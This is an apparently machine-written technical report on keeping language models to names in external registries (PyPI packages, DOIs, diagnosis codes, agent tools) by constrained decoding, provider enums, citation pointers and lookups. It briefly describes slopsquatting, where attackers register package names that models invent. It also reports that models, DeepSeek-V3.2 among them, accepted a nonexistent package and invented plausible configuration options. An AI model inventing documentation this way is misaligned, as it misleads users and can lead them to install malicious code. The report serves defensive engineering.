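# Restricting AI models to names and actions that exist in an external registry

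## Identifiers, registries and the case for restricting a model to real entries

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, often have to write names from an external list, such as the name of a software package, the identifier of a scientific paper, the code for a diagnosis, or an action that a program may carry out. Sometimes a model writes a name that isn't on the list. One way developers can try to prevent this is to block, while the model is writing, every continuation that can't lead to a listed name. Another is to check each finished name and reject it if it isn't listed.

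*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) examined 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 percent of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in four large collections of papers and estimated that 146,932 invented references entered those collections in 2025.

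### How a model writes a name

A language model writes in tokens, which are short strings, often fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary. The name `google-protobuf` might take four of them: `google`, `-`, `proto` and `buf`. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

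p(v | text so far) = exp(ℓ_v) / Σ_u exp(ℓ_u)

Here ℓ_v is the score of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The system draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities at each step. If the four tokens above had probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 (made-up figures), the model would write the name about 8% of the time.

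This calculation does not involve checking names against a list of packages. Because exponentials are always positive, softmax gives every token, and therefore every string of tokens, some probability, whether or not the string names a real package. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, but an invented name can be very probable, so this step may not exclude it.

The scores come from training. In the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, with no label marking any statement as true or false. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but arbitrary facts that the text rarely mentions cannot be predicted this way. It compares the task to guessing a pet's birthday from its photograph, where skill at reading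 photographs doesn't help. The paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), gives a statistical argument that a model will produce some incorrect statements where it cannot tell them from facts. Most later grading makes this worse because it rewards a guess over an admission of uncertainty.

Package names follow regular patterns, as spelling does, but whether anyone has registered a particular combination of words is nearly arbitrary, like a birthday. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of `google-protobuf` in their paper on *PackMonitor*, a system that restricts package names during generation. Protocol Buffers is a Google format for exchanging data, and Python code loads it as `google.protobuf`, so `google-protobuf` is a reasonable guess at what to install. The package's actual name is `protobuf`.

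Models that make such mistakes can usually produce many real names as well. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) includes an example in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was asked for Python packages that work with weather-forecasting tools. Its answer mixed two real packages, `cffi` and `iris`, with two invented ones, `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, and the form of the names does not show which are real.

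The false name can also come from the user. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with a request for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that does not exist, and 16 answered as if it did. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. Since the prompt contained the name, the test measures readiness to accept a false name more than any tendency to invent one. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 did invent the configuration options, which look exactly like documentation.

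### Registries, entries and identifiers

A *registry* is a list outside the model that anyone with access can check a name against. An *entry* is one item in the list, and an *identifier* is the string that picks out an entry. This report refers to four kinds of registry throughout.

PyPI, the public index of Python packages, held 706,618 names when Liu and colleagues copied it, and npm is the equivalent for JavaScript. A single install command downloads whatever package is registered under the name it is given, so a wrong name can install the wrong package as well as mislead a reader.

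Publishers give most scientific papers a digital object identifier (DOI), such as 10.1006/jmbi.1998.2354. The part before the slash identifies the string as a DOI and identifies the organisation that registered it. That organisation chooses the rest. *Numbering*, a chapter of the International DOI Foundation's handbook, calls a DOI an "opaque string", meaning that the only secure way to learn what it refers to is to read the record that the registrant deposited. Yet this DOI contains what look like a journal abbreviation and a year, and a model can easily learn to continue a pattern like that.

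American hospitals record diagnoses in a classification called ICD-10-CM, where C78.31 means a cancer that has spread to the larynx. The code was not valid until October 1, 2026, when it took effect as one of 190 additions, alongside 30 deletions, according to *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, a notice from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists.

An agent is a model that acts through other software by calling tools, each of which has a name. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, a server responds to a request for its tools with a list of those currently available, giving each one's unique name and a description of the inputs it accepts. The agent then calls a tool by name. This list serves as the registry. It may have only a few entries, and the server may show different callers different lists, depending on their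 permissions.

In all four cases, an identifier works only if it is on the list. Users cannot install a package from PyPI under a name that PyPI does not list, and a server cannot run a tool it does not have. A paper's title is different because a paper can exist without being in any catalogue. A failed search for a title is therefore weaker evidence of invention than a DOI that does not resolve.

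A model can produce an *invented identifier*, which matches no entry in the registry, or a *wrong entry*, which is real but is not the one the task or claim needs. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Boudourides, 2026) gives a small example of both. Given the authors, title and year of 50 publications, gpt-4.1-mini left the DOI blank for 38 and supplied a wrong one for the other 12. Eight of the wrong DOIs did not resolve, and four led to other records. A filter that checked only whether each DOI exists would have stopped the eight but passed the four.

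That test used one small model without access to a search engine. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three stronger models web search and asked them for the full bibliographic records of 931 real papers. Only 50.9 percent of the records were entirely correct, and accuracy on individual fields was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, much as OpenAI's account of rare facts would predict. Some faulty records had a single wrong field, while in others the author, title and venue were all wrong because the model had substituted a different record.

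### Five questions about one name

Suppose a developer asks for a Python package that reads Protocol Buffers, and the model replies with an install command. We can ask five questions about the package name in that command.

1. *Is it well formed?* The Python Packaging User Guide's *Names and normalization* allows only unaccented letters, digits, periods, underscores and hyphens, with a letter or digit at each end. `google-protobuf` passes. `protobuf-` does not.
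2. *Does it exist?* `protobuf` is on PyPI, and `google-protobuf` was not in the copy that Liu and colleagues used. Software has to standardise spelling before it compares: under the same guide, `Google.Protobuf` and `google_protobuf` are both just other ways of writing `google-protobuf`, and so equally absent.
3. *Is it the relevant entry?* `requests`, a popular package for fetching web pages, exists as surely as `protobuf` does. It is no help with Protocol Buffers.
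4. *Is the entry trustworthy?* Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and according to Churilov neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and wait for someone to install it, a practice known as *slopsquatting*. If that happened to `google-protobuf`, the answer to question 2 would change from no to yes, and the name would have become more dangerous.
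5. *Is it used with its true meaning?* A model can pick the right package and still be wrong about it. Code that installs `protobuf` and then tries to load a module called `protobuf` will fail, because the module's name is `google.protobuf`. With a diagnosis code, the equivalent is a real code attached to a condition it does not stand for.

A registry lookup checks whether a name exists. A format rule can check whether the name is well formed without a registry, but this is unnecessary if the lookup succeeds. A live lookup has three possible outcomes. Churilov counted a name as existing if the registry returned its page, absent if the registry reported no such page, and unknown if anything else happened, such as a timeout or a server error.

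A lookup helps partly with question 3 when the registry's record contains enough detail for a comparison. The record behind a DOI includes a title, so software can detect that the model wrote a different one, but it cannot detect that a correctly identified paper fails to support the sentence that cites it. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that a citation-checking framework called CiteTracer separates the questions "does this source exist?" and "does it support the claim?". Question 4 requires other evidence, such as a database of known malicious packages, which is itself an incomplete registry.

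The answer to question 5 usually depends on material that no list of identifiers contains. The CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) tell coders to review every section to understand the rules for coding properly. Those rules govern when a code applies, which can't be determined from the code's existence alone.

### The argument for restriction

The case for restricting a model to registry entries, in its most ambitious form, has five premises:

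1. It is possible to decide whether an identifier is in the registry.
2. The enforcement mechanism never lets a non-member through.
3. The registry is complete, current and honest.
4. The mechanism covers every route by which an identifier takes effect.
5. A real entry is a safe and correct one.

If all five hold, everything the model names, and everything that happens as a result, is safe and correct.

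Liu and colleagues argue for restricting a model to real package names, which is possible because a finite list of them exists. Most false statements are harder to prevent because nobody has a finite list of the true ones. With the list of packages, a program can work out at each step which tokens could still lead to a listed name. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, so softmax gives those tokens a probability of zero. Prompting and retraining only shift the scores, so the model can still invent names. In figures that Liu and colleagues cite for one coding model, putting real package names into the prompt cut the share of invented packages from 16.14 to 12.24 percent, and retraining cut it to 2.66 percent. The remaining invented names are still a security risk because an attacker needs only one of them.

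The guarantee explicitly depends on a third premise, that the list is correct and complete. These requirements can conflict. A copy of PyPI refreshed this morning includes any malicious packages uploaded last night, while a copy from last year excludes them but also lacks every legitimate package added since.

On the fourth premise, their system monitors chat answers for `pip install` commands. It does not cover coding agents working through a whole task. It also does not cover requirements files, which list packages for an installer to read, even though an invented name in one reaches the same installer.

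The fifth premise goes beyond what Liu and colleagues assert, since they distinguish a valid package name from a program that runs. The Model Context Protocol specification makes a related distinction for agents. It describes the identifier a server issues for something like an open shopping basket as "a name, not a capability", and advises servers that authenticate their callers to check authorization each time a caller sends the identifier back.

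The first four premises support only the conclusion that every identifier which takes effect names an entry. This answers question 2. The answers to questions 3, 4 and 5 depend on the fifth premise, although the word "honest" in the third helps with trust. A defender of restriction can drop the fifth premise and settle for the smaller conclusion, which may be useful on its own. But anyone who treats a zero rate of invented names as proof that an answer is safe to act on is, at least implicitly, assuming the fifth premise.

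The following sections test these premises against evidence from code generation, citation tools, medical coding and software agents. They begin with the second premise and how a decoder enforces it.

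## How a decoder is made to produce only listed entries

The second premise of the argument for restriction is that the enforcement mechanism never lets through a name or action that isn't in the registry. *Constrained decoding* is the most direct way to satisfy this premise. The decoder is the software that turns a model's logits into text, and it can change the logits before it selects each token. In constrained decoding, it blocks every token that cannot lead to a permitted output. The model needs no further training.

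*Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) describes the general method as a loop. The decoder builds a *mask*, which lists which tokens are permitted and which are blocked at this point. It applies the mask to the logits and samples one of the permitted tokens. It then uses that token to update its record of its position in the constraint, and builds the next mask from that record.

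### A registry of three packages

Suppose PyPI held only three packages: `pillow` (for images), `pypdf` (for PDF files) and `pyyaml` (for YAML, a configuration format). A user wants to extract tables from a PDF, and the model is about to write `pip install pypdf-tables`, but the registry has no package with that name.

Before the model runs, a program compiles the registry into a *prefix tree*, or trie, which stores each shared beginning only once. All three names start with `p`, so one branch leaves the root. It splits after `p`, separating `pillow` from the other two names, which split after `py`. The program also marks the node where each name ends.

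A prefix tree is a simple kind of finite automaton, which is a set of states joined by transitions, each labelled with a character. One state is the start and some are accepting states, where the text may stop. In the tree, every state is the beginning of some name, and the accepting states are the complete names. If the decoder is in state s and considers a token v, it follows the characters of v one after another from s. Write δ*(s, v) for the state it arrives at, if there is one. The tokens that can continue the name are then

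A(s) = { v : δ*(s, v) exists }

Every path in the tree leads to at least one real name, so the decoder can always complete an entry after choosing a token in A(s). *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) gives the same condition for constraints in general: a token is valid if adding it to the text still leaves a prefix of some permitted string.

The end of the name needs its own rule. In an install command a space or a newline ends it, and the decoder permits these only when s is an accepting state. The mask then replaces each logit ℓ_v with

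ℓ′_v = ℓ_v if v is permitted, and −∞ if it is not

After softmax, the permitted tokens divide the whole probability among themselves in their original proportions.

Let the model's vocabulary contain every single character plus the longer tokens `py`, `pdf`, `yaml`, `pillow` and `-tables`. The decoder goes through these steps:

| Name so far | Permitted tokens | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `p`, `py`, `pillow` | `py` |
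| `py` | `p`, `y`, `pdf`, `yaml` | `pdf` |
| `pypdf` | space, newline | newline |

The mask changes the result in the last row. Suppose the model gives `-tables` a probability of 0.70, a newline 0.15, a space 0.05 and everything else 0.10 (again, made-up figures). No entry continues past `pypdf`, so the mask leaves only the newline and the space. Their probabilities become 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 and 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. Either way, the package name is `pypdf`. If the decoder draws the space, it returns to the root of the tree and can begin a second package name.

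Some names in real registries are the beginnings of other names. If this registry also listed `pypdf2`, the node for `pypdf` would be an accepting state with a further branch, and after `pypdf` the decoder would allow `2` as well as the newline and the space.

### Tokens that do not line up with characters

The tree above has one character on each branch, but the model writes tokens of varying length. With the example vocabulary, the model can write `pypdf` as `py` and `pdf`, as `p`, `y` and `pdf`, or letter by letter. A token can also run past the end of a name. If the vocabulary included the token `f-`, a decoder that had reached `pypd` would have to block `f-` but permit `f`. An equivalent problem occurs in programming languages, where tokens straddle the boundaries between the language's words and symbols. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this "token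 misalignment" and identifies it as the main source of complexity in building such decoders.

One solution is to split every name into tokens in advance with the model's tokenizer and build the tree from those tokens. The permitted tokens are then easy to find because they are the branches leaving the current node. But the tree works with only one tokenizer, and it blocks every other token sequence that spells the same name.

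The alternative is to keep the tree in characters and work out which tokens fit. The simplest method checks every token in the vocabulary, character by character from the current state, at every step, and vocabularies now contain between 32,000 and 262,000 tokens. PackMonitor, the package-name system from the previous section, avoids most of this work by storing the model's vocabulary as a prefix tree too and walking through both trees together. After `py`, the registry continues only with `p` or `y`, so the program can discard every token that starts with any other character without checking each one. Under `p`, the registry continues only with `d`, so the program also discards tokens such as `pa` and `print`. The tokens that remain at the end of the walk make up A(s).

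Koo and colleagues reach the same result through automata theory. They model the conversion of tokens into text as a transducer, a machine that reads tokens and outputs characters, and feed its output to the automaton for the constraint. A standard operation merges the two into one automaton that reads tokens directly. They prove that any token sequence it accepts spells a permitted string.

Software can also do the matching before generation starts. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, build a tree of usable tokens for each state of the automaton, and the decoder reads its masks from these trees. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, treat each token in the vocabulary as a search pattern and the paths of the registry tree as the text to search. The Aho–Corasick algorithm (1975) finds all the patterns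 in one pass, which gives the list of permitted tokens at every node. During generation the decoder only looks up this list, which takes 0.65 microseconds. For 1,000 names, preparing this character tree took about as long as preparing a tree built from tokens (35 and 37 milliseconds), but for 10,000 names the character tree took 52 milliseconds and the token tree took 369.

### Soundness and completeness

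*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for constraining generated programs, defines two properties of constrained decoders. A decoder is *sound* if every string it returns satisfies the constraint, and *complete* if every string that satisfies the constraint has a nonzero probability of being returned. For a registry, a sound decoder never produces an invented identifier, and a complete decoder can produce every entry.

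Masking ensures that any name the decoder completes is a registry entry. The name starts as the empty string, which is a prefix of every entry. At each step, only tokens that keep the name a prefix of some entry have a probability above zero, so it remains a prefix throughout. The decoder can end the name only at an accepting state, where the name is a complete entry.

This argument holds for any finite logits, including those of a badly trained model. It also holds for a prompt with an explicit instruction to use `pypdf-tables`, because the prompt can change the logits but not the tree.

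The proof assumes that the decoder finishes the name. If generation stops at a length limit, the output might be `pypd`, which is a prefix of an entry but not an entry. The decoder could also get stuck, with every token blocked, if the vocabulary has no way to spell the rest of the name. Koo and colleagues give the example of a constraint that accepts hexadecimal numbers, which can include the letters a to f, used with a vocabulary that has only digits. A vocabulary that includes every character as its own token avoids this.

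Completeness, meaning that the decoder can produce every listed entry, is harder to guarantee. Ordinary sampling from the full softmax gives every permitted token a nonzero probability, so every entry can be produced. A decoder that always takes the most likely token produces only one answer per prompt, so it can't be complete. Nagy and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee for two common methods that sample from only the most likely tokens. If the prefix check never rejects a prefix that could still become a valid answer, the constrained decoder can return every valid answer that the unconstrained one could, with at least as high a probability.

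Masking raises the probability of every valid answer, but it can raise some more than others and so distort the model's choice among the entries. A decoder can be sound and complete and still give most of the probability to the wrong package. It is also complete only for the exact strings on the list. PyPI treats `pyyaml` and `PyYAML` as the same name, so users can install the package with either spelling, but a tree that holds only the lower-case form blocks `PyYAML`.

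### From encyclopedia titles to grammars

Researchers have used prefix trees to restrict neural models to catalogue entries since at least 2020, when *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues) introduced GENRE, a model that identifies which Wikipedia article a phrase refers to. Earlier systems mostly stored a vector for each article and compared the text with all of them, whereas GENRE writes the article's title token by token. Its prefix tree, built from the tokens of about six million titles, had some 17 million internal nodes and took up about 600 megabytes. The decoder used beam search, which keeps the best few partial titles at each step and extends all of them, so its running time did not depend on the number of titles.

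De Cao and colleagues also ran GENRE without the tree. Its average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) across six test sets was 79.6 with no constraint and 85.1 when the decoder could write only Wikipedia titles. The score rose to 88.8 when each phrase came with a short list of candidates. The constraint therefore improved accuracy as well as validity, presumably because it often turned a nearly correct title into the correct one. However, GENRE had been trained for this task, and a title usually resembles the phrase that refers to it, whereas neither condition holds for a general chatbot choosing a package.

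A second version of GENRE annotated whole documents. It copied the text, put brackets around each phrase that named something, and added the matching title in a second pair of brackets. The tree applied only inside that second pair. *GenIE* (2021) extended this to statements of fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Its decoder used one tree for the names of things and another for the names of relations, depending on the position in the statement.

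Geng, Josifoski and colleagues (2023), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, replaced such special-purpose arrangements with formal grammars. A grammar is a set of rules for building permitted strings. The user writes the grammar, a parser uses it to work out which tokens can follow the text so far, and the software masks the rest. In one test, general-purpose models were given a few examples and had to extract facts from text using only the names of 2.7 million entities and 888 relations in the Wikidata database. The constraint raised the F1 score of LLaMA-33B from 17.5 to 36.0, slightly above the 34.8 of a version of GenIE trained for the task. With the constraint, LLaMA-33B used only real Wikidata names, but its precision was 39.3 percent, meaning that about six in ten of the facts it extracted were wrong.

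Geng and colleagues could not apply their method to OpenAI's models because it needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step, which OpenAI's service did not provide. According to Xu and Bouyarmane, the major providers now offer constrained decoding but limit the length of the list of allowed entries.

### PackMonitor

PackMonitor applies the method to package names. It must first determine when to switch the mask on, since a model that could write only package names would be useless. As the model writes its answer, a parser distinguishes prose from code blocks, and installation commands from other lines of code. When a line in a code block begins with `pip install`, the mask applies to each package name that follows, until the end of the line. The rest of the answer is unconstrained, so an invented package can still appear in the prose or in an installation method the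 parser does not recognise.

The second problem is size. The automaton covers all 706,618 names in the PyPI copy and takes 4.4 seconds to build. Rebuilding it for each answer made generation take 2.8 to 6.2 times as long. PackMonitor therefore builds it once, saves it, and loads the saved copy in less than a tenth of a second. For an imaginary registry of three million names, building took 21 seconds and loading took a quarter of a second.

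Liu and colleagues tested five open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. They ran 1,000 rounds on each model with HFuzzer, a testing tool which uses another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programming tasks designed to draw out invented packages. They compared PackMonitor with retrieval, which adds the names of real packages to the prompt, and with self-refinement, which asks the model to check and rewrite its own answer. The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist, and the last column shows how much PackMonitor increased generation time.

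| Model | No measure | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Both | PackMonitor | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 6.17% | 0% | 13% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 1.30% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 2.54% | 0% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 4.34% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 4.76% | 0% | 8% |

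The zeros are expected from the soundness proof, so the experiment mainly tests whether the software works as designed. The other columns are more informative. Retrieval made little difference to most of the models and slightly raised the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder. Self-refinement lowered the rate for every model, but never below 1.95 percent. The lowest rate among the alternatives was 1.30 percent, for CodeLlama with both measures, but the number of packages it recommended also fell from 1,004 to 231, so part of the improvement may only reflect fewer recommendations.

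Liu and colleagues report that the models recommended a comparable number of packages with PackMonitor's mask and without it, which matters because PackMonitor might also have reached zero by making them recommend fewer. The claim holds for four models, whose totals fell by at most 11 percent. CodeLlama's total rose by about half, from 1,004 without the mask to 1,514 with it, and the paper does not explain why.

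PackMonitor added between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds per answer. Retrieval was slower than PackMonitor on all five models. Self-refinement was slower on three and a little faster on the two Llama models.

The comparison with fine-tuning (further training on examples free of invented packages) used a different set of tasks because the fine-tuned models no longer followed instructions well enough for HFuzzer. Fine-tuning reduced CodeLlama's rate of invented packages from 26.28 to 10.27 percent and left DeepSeek-Coder, the coding model in the earlier figures, at 2.66 percent. PackMonitor again reduced both to zero. Fine-tuning also substantially lowered scores on HumanEval, a standard test in which models write short Python functions. The share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 72.6 to 45.7 percent for DeepSeek-Coder and from 18.3 to 4.3 percent for CodeLlama.

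PackMonitor did not change the HumanEval scores of any of the five models. This is good evidence that the parser doesn't switch the mask on by accident, but weak evidence about anything else, because writing a short function rarely involves an installation command, and a mask that stays off can't change the score.

Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the substituted packages were the right ones. When the mask stops a model from writing `google-protobuf`, the model has to write another name, which counts as a success in the table whether it is `protobuf` or a package unrelated to the task.

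### Large and changing catalogues

Recommendation services now use the same method on catalogues much larger than PyPI. The model identifies a video or a shop by writing a *Semantic ID*, a short series of codes that a program derives from the item's content, so that similar items tend to share their first codes. Each code is a single token, which avoids the problem of misaligned tokens. However, stepping through a tree node by node is slow on accelerators, the chips that run these models, because they are designed to do the same arithmetic on large blocks of data at once.

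*Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Heldt and colleagues, 2026) solves this for YouTube by flattening the tree into arrays. In the three-package example, with whole tokens on the branches and the root numbered 0, `pillow` leads from the root to node 1 and `py` to node 2. From node 2, `pdf` leads to node 3 and `yaml` to node 4. One array lists the branches in the order of the nodes they leave: `pillow`, `py`, `pdf`, `yaml`. A second lists the nodes they lead to: 1, 2, 3, 4. A third gives the position, counting from zero, at which each node's branches begin, plus a closing 4: 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4. The branches of node 2 run from position 2 up to, but not including, position 4, so the program reads `pdf` and `yaml` in a single block. It always reads a block of the same length and blanks out any branches that belong to other nodes, because accelerators work best when every step has the same shape.

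Su and colleagues used this method to restrict a model of 3 billion parameters to about 20 million videos uploaded in the previous seven days. The mask added 0.033 milliseconds per step, or 0.25 percent of the running time. An ordinary prefix tree on the main processor, which forced the accelerator to wait at each step, added 31.3 milliseconds. The arrays need about 90 megabytes of memory per million videos. In a live trial, every recommended video was within the seven-day limit, and views of videos less than a week old rose by 5.1 percent.

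Two of the comparison methods each lack one of the properties defined above. The first stores a compressed fingerprint of every valid prefix. Different prefixes can share a fingerprint, and 2.1 percent of the invalid ones passed, so the method is not sound. The second checks only the model's 50 most likely tokens at each step. Permitted videos often begin with a token outside those 50, and the decoder can't produce those videos, so the method is not complete.

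The YouTube arrays require a list that stays fixed while the model writes. At Uber Eats, the list depends on the customer and on what the model has already written, so it changes from one token to the next. *LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) describes a search engine in which a 0.6-billion-parameter model writes a whole page of results, with twenty restaurants or shops and several items under each. Every store must exist and deliver to the customer's address, and no store or chain may appear twice. Every item must be on the menu of the store above it.

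Identifiers in this catalogue are much sparser than package names. A store's Semantic ID has five codes, which allow about 2 × 10^16 combinations, but the catalogue uses only about a million. Fewer than one in ten billion well-formed identifiers refers to a real store or item, so a model has almost no chance of guessing one at random.

Fang and colleagues number the entries in the order in which they occur in the tree, so the entries below any node form an unbroken range. The decoder permits a branch if its range contains more eligible entries than used ones, where a used entry is an eligible one that the page can no longer repeat. In the small registry, `pillow` is entry 0, `pypdf` is 1 and `pyyaml` is 2. If a company allows only the last two and the answer has already listed `pypdf`, the decoder blocks `pillow` at the root because entry 0 is not eligible. It permits `py` because that branch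 covers two eligible entries and only one is used. At the next step it blocks `pdf`, whose only eligible entry is used, and permits `yaml`. Counting before each step also keeps the decoder from entering a branch whose eligible entries are all used. Every customer shares the same trees, and only the lists of eligible and used entries change.

Fang and colleagues removed the rules in turn to show what each contributes. Without the trees and the lists, the pages still had the right format and filled all twenty places, but none of the stores existed. With the trees but no filter for the customer's location, every store was real, but 99.7 percent of them did not deliver to the address. A registry that isn't filtered for the customer can therefore prevent every invented identifier while almost all the entries produced are still wrong.

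With all the rules on, they checked the finished pages against the catalogue using separately written queries, so that the test would be less likely to repeat a mistake in the decoder's code. They found no violations among 2.4 million stores and 11.9 million items, but they did not check the rule on chains. The slowdown was larger than PackMonitor's, partly because the model is so small that the mask takes up a larger share of the time. In a direct implementation, each token took about five times as long as in unconstrained decoding. Running the tree search on the main processor while the accelerator ran the model, along with some smaller changes, reduced this to about 1.7 times.

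Fang and colleagues tried three encodings in general grammar software, and none worked adequately. The exact encoding failed to compile, and another ran 100 times slower than their own code. The third compiled but accepted every well-formed item identifier, real or not.

Fang and colleagues did not measure whether the recommendations were good. Xu and Bouyarmane measured accuracy when they gave a model all 74,719 codes in the 2026 edition of ICD-10-CM as its permitted list. Every answer was a valid diagnosis code, but none was correct. They attribute the errors to the model's limits at that scale, since the model itself ranks the codes that the mask permits.

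## Lookups, closed lists and pointers outside the decoder

PackMonitor and the systems at YouTube and Uber Eats change the model's logits, which only someone who runs the model can do. Many developers instead use a model through a provider's API, which takes a prompt and returns text. They can still restrict what the model names by having the provider apply a mask, or by having the model choose from a numbered list or point into documents they supply. They can also look up each name after the model writes it.

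### Letting the provider apply the mask

The large providers let a developer attach a schema to a request. A schema lists the fields an answer must have and what each field may contain. An *enum* field accepts only listed values, so a company that allows three packages can define a field whose only values are `pillow`, `pypdf` and `pyyaml`. OpenAI promises in *Structured outputs* that the model will not invent an enum value. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the mechanism as constrained decoding with a grammar compiled from the schema.

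Both companies warn that, despite the guarantee, an answer may not fit the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit. Anthropic adds that Claude may return a listed value with different capitalisation, typically in the first letter of a word after a space, and that the response completes without an error. A package name with changed capitals would still work on PyPI, but software that compares strings exactly would reject it. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing values, and to avoid lists in which two values differ only in their capitals.

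OpenAI warns that the model always tries to follow the schema, which can lead to hallucinations when the input is unrelated to it. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return an empty value or a set sentence in such cases. With an enum, this works only if the developer has included that value in the list. Google's *Structured outputs* tells developers to validate values in their own application and to plan for answers that fit the schema but are wrong.

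An enum needs only one call. The first request with a new schema can be slower because the provider has to compile the schema into a grammar. Anthropic keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use and stops any compilation that takes longer than 180 seconds.

### Ten thousand values

OpenAI allows up to 1,000 enum values in a schema, and PyPI has about 700 times that many package names. If a single field has more than 250 values, their combined length may not exceed 15,000 characters, so 1,000 package names in one field could average at most 15 characters each.

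A developer describes hitting this limit when it was 500 in the OpenAI forum post *500 Enums Limitation in Structured Output*. The API rejected a request whose schema had 520 values. The error message suggested using fewer values or setting `strict` to false, but the second option also removes the guarantee.

Other providers' limits are less definite. Google Cloud's *Structured output* warns that enums with many values can make a request fail. The schema also counts towards the input limit, so a long list takes up room in every prompt. Anthropic doesn't publish a maximum number of values, but it limits the size of the compiled grammar and returns an error if a schema is too complex. PackMonitor can use a far longer list because it compiles the list once and reuses it, whereas a provider has to accept new schemas from any customer at any time.

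The company dottxt, which sells structured generation software, proposes supplying the values separately from the schema. Its *Your enum has 10,000 values. The model needs 6* gives the example of a shop with more than 10,000 product categories. The schema describes the category only as a string. When a request arrives, a search finds the six categories that suit the product, and the software merges them into the schema before it builds the mask. A hospital could do the same with a field for drug allergies, narrowing hundreds of thousands of drug terms to those relevant to one patient's notes.

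A developer can get a similar result by writing the six values into an ordinary enum for each request, but then nearly every request has a new schema. Anthropic's API has to compile each new schema and can't reuse any stored processing of the conversation so far. Either way, the model can name only the categories the search returns. If the search misses the right category, the model has to pick one of six wrong ones, and the answer still passes as valid.

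### Choosing by number

Developers can also leave the names out of the schema. Software searches the registry, puts the best matches in the prompt with numbers beside them, and restricts the answer to those numbers, perhaps with 0 for "none of these". It then converts the chosen number into the matching entry. The schema is the same every time, so the provider compiles it once, and the model can't misspell names because it doesn't write them. This method requires a search before the call and a somewhat longer prompt.

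Searching the registry guarantees real names only if the model is also restricted to the results. In Liu and colleagues' tests, models with retrieval alone still invented packages because they could write other names. Mistakes can also be harder to find afterwards when the model answers with a list number. If it answers 4 when it should have answered 3, the software accepts the answer, and a log that contains only the digit doesn't show which name the model chose unless someone also saved the list in its original order.

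### Pointers into supplied documents

A similar method works for quotations. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that divides each document a developer supplies into sentences, or uses the developer's own divisions. As Claude writes its answer, it uses a standard format to mark the locations of the passages it relies on. Software then turns each location into a quotation copied from the document.

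In Anthropic's example, a document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When asked for the colour of the grass, Claude answers "green" with a pointer to the first 20 characters of the document, and the API returns the first sentence as the cited text. Claude can't misquote the sentence because it doesn't retype it.

In the May 2026 version of *Citations*, Anthropic guaranteed that every citation contains a valid pointer to the supplied documents. These documents serve as a small registry that the developer assembles for each request. If one of them cites a paper that does not exist, a valid pointer can lead to that citation. A valid pointer also doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the claim attached to it.

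The usual failure is a missing pointer. Anthropic does not guarantee a citation for every value a developer requests, and tells developers to check for gaps. Citations add slightly to the input, but Anthropic does not count the quoted text as output, so using them can cost less than asking the model to copy out quotations.

Developers can't combine citations with Anthropic's JSON schemas, because citations have to appear between pieces of ordinary text. A hospital might want a diagnosis code from a closed list and a pointer to the sentence in the patient's record that justifies it. Anthropic suggests asking for one line of text per field and splitting the lines afterwards. That produces the pointer, but decoding doesn't restrict the code to the list, so the hospital would have to look the code up afterwards.

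### Rejecting a name after the model has written it

A lookup check works with any model and a registry of any size. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a system that extracts package names from a model's answer and tests them. If it judges any name to be invented, it asks the model again, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.2. The software divides every logit by the temperature before softmax, so a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. This makes the next attempt more likely to contain a different name, though that name may also be invented. When the retries run out, the system passes the task to a second model and starts again.

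If the software withholds every answer that fails the lookup, no name that the registry returns as absent gets through. It also needs a rule for whether to block or allow a name when the lookup times out. Churilov used a much stricter test, counting a name as absent only if two separate methods agreed in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. That suits a study, but a user waiting for an answer needs a quicker decision.

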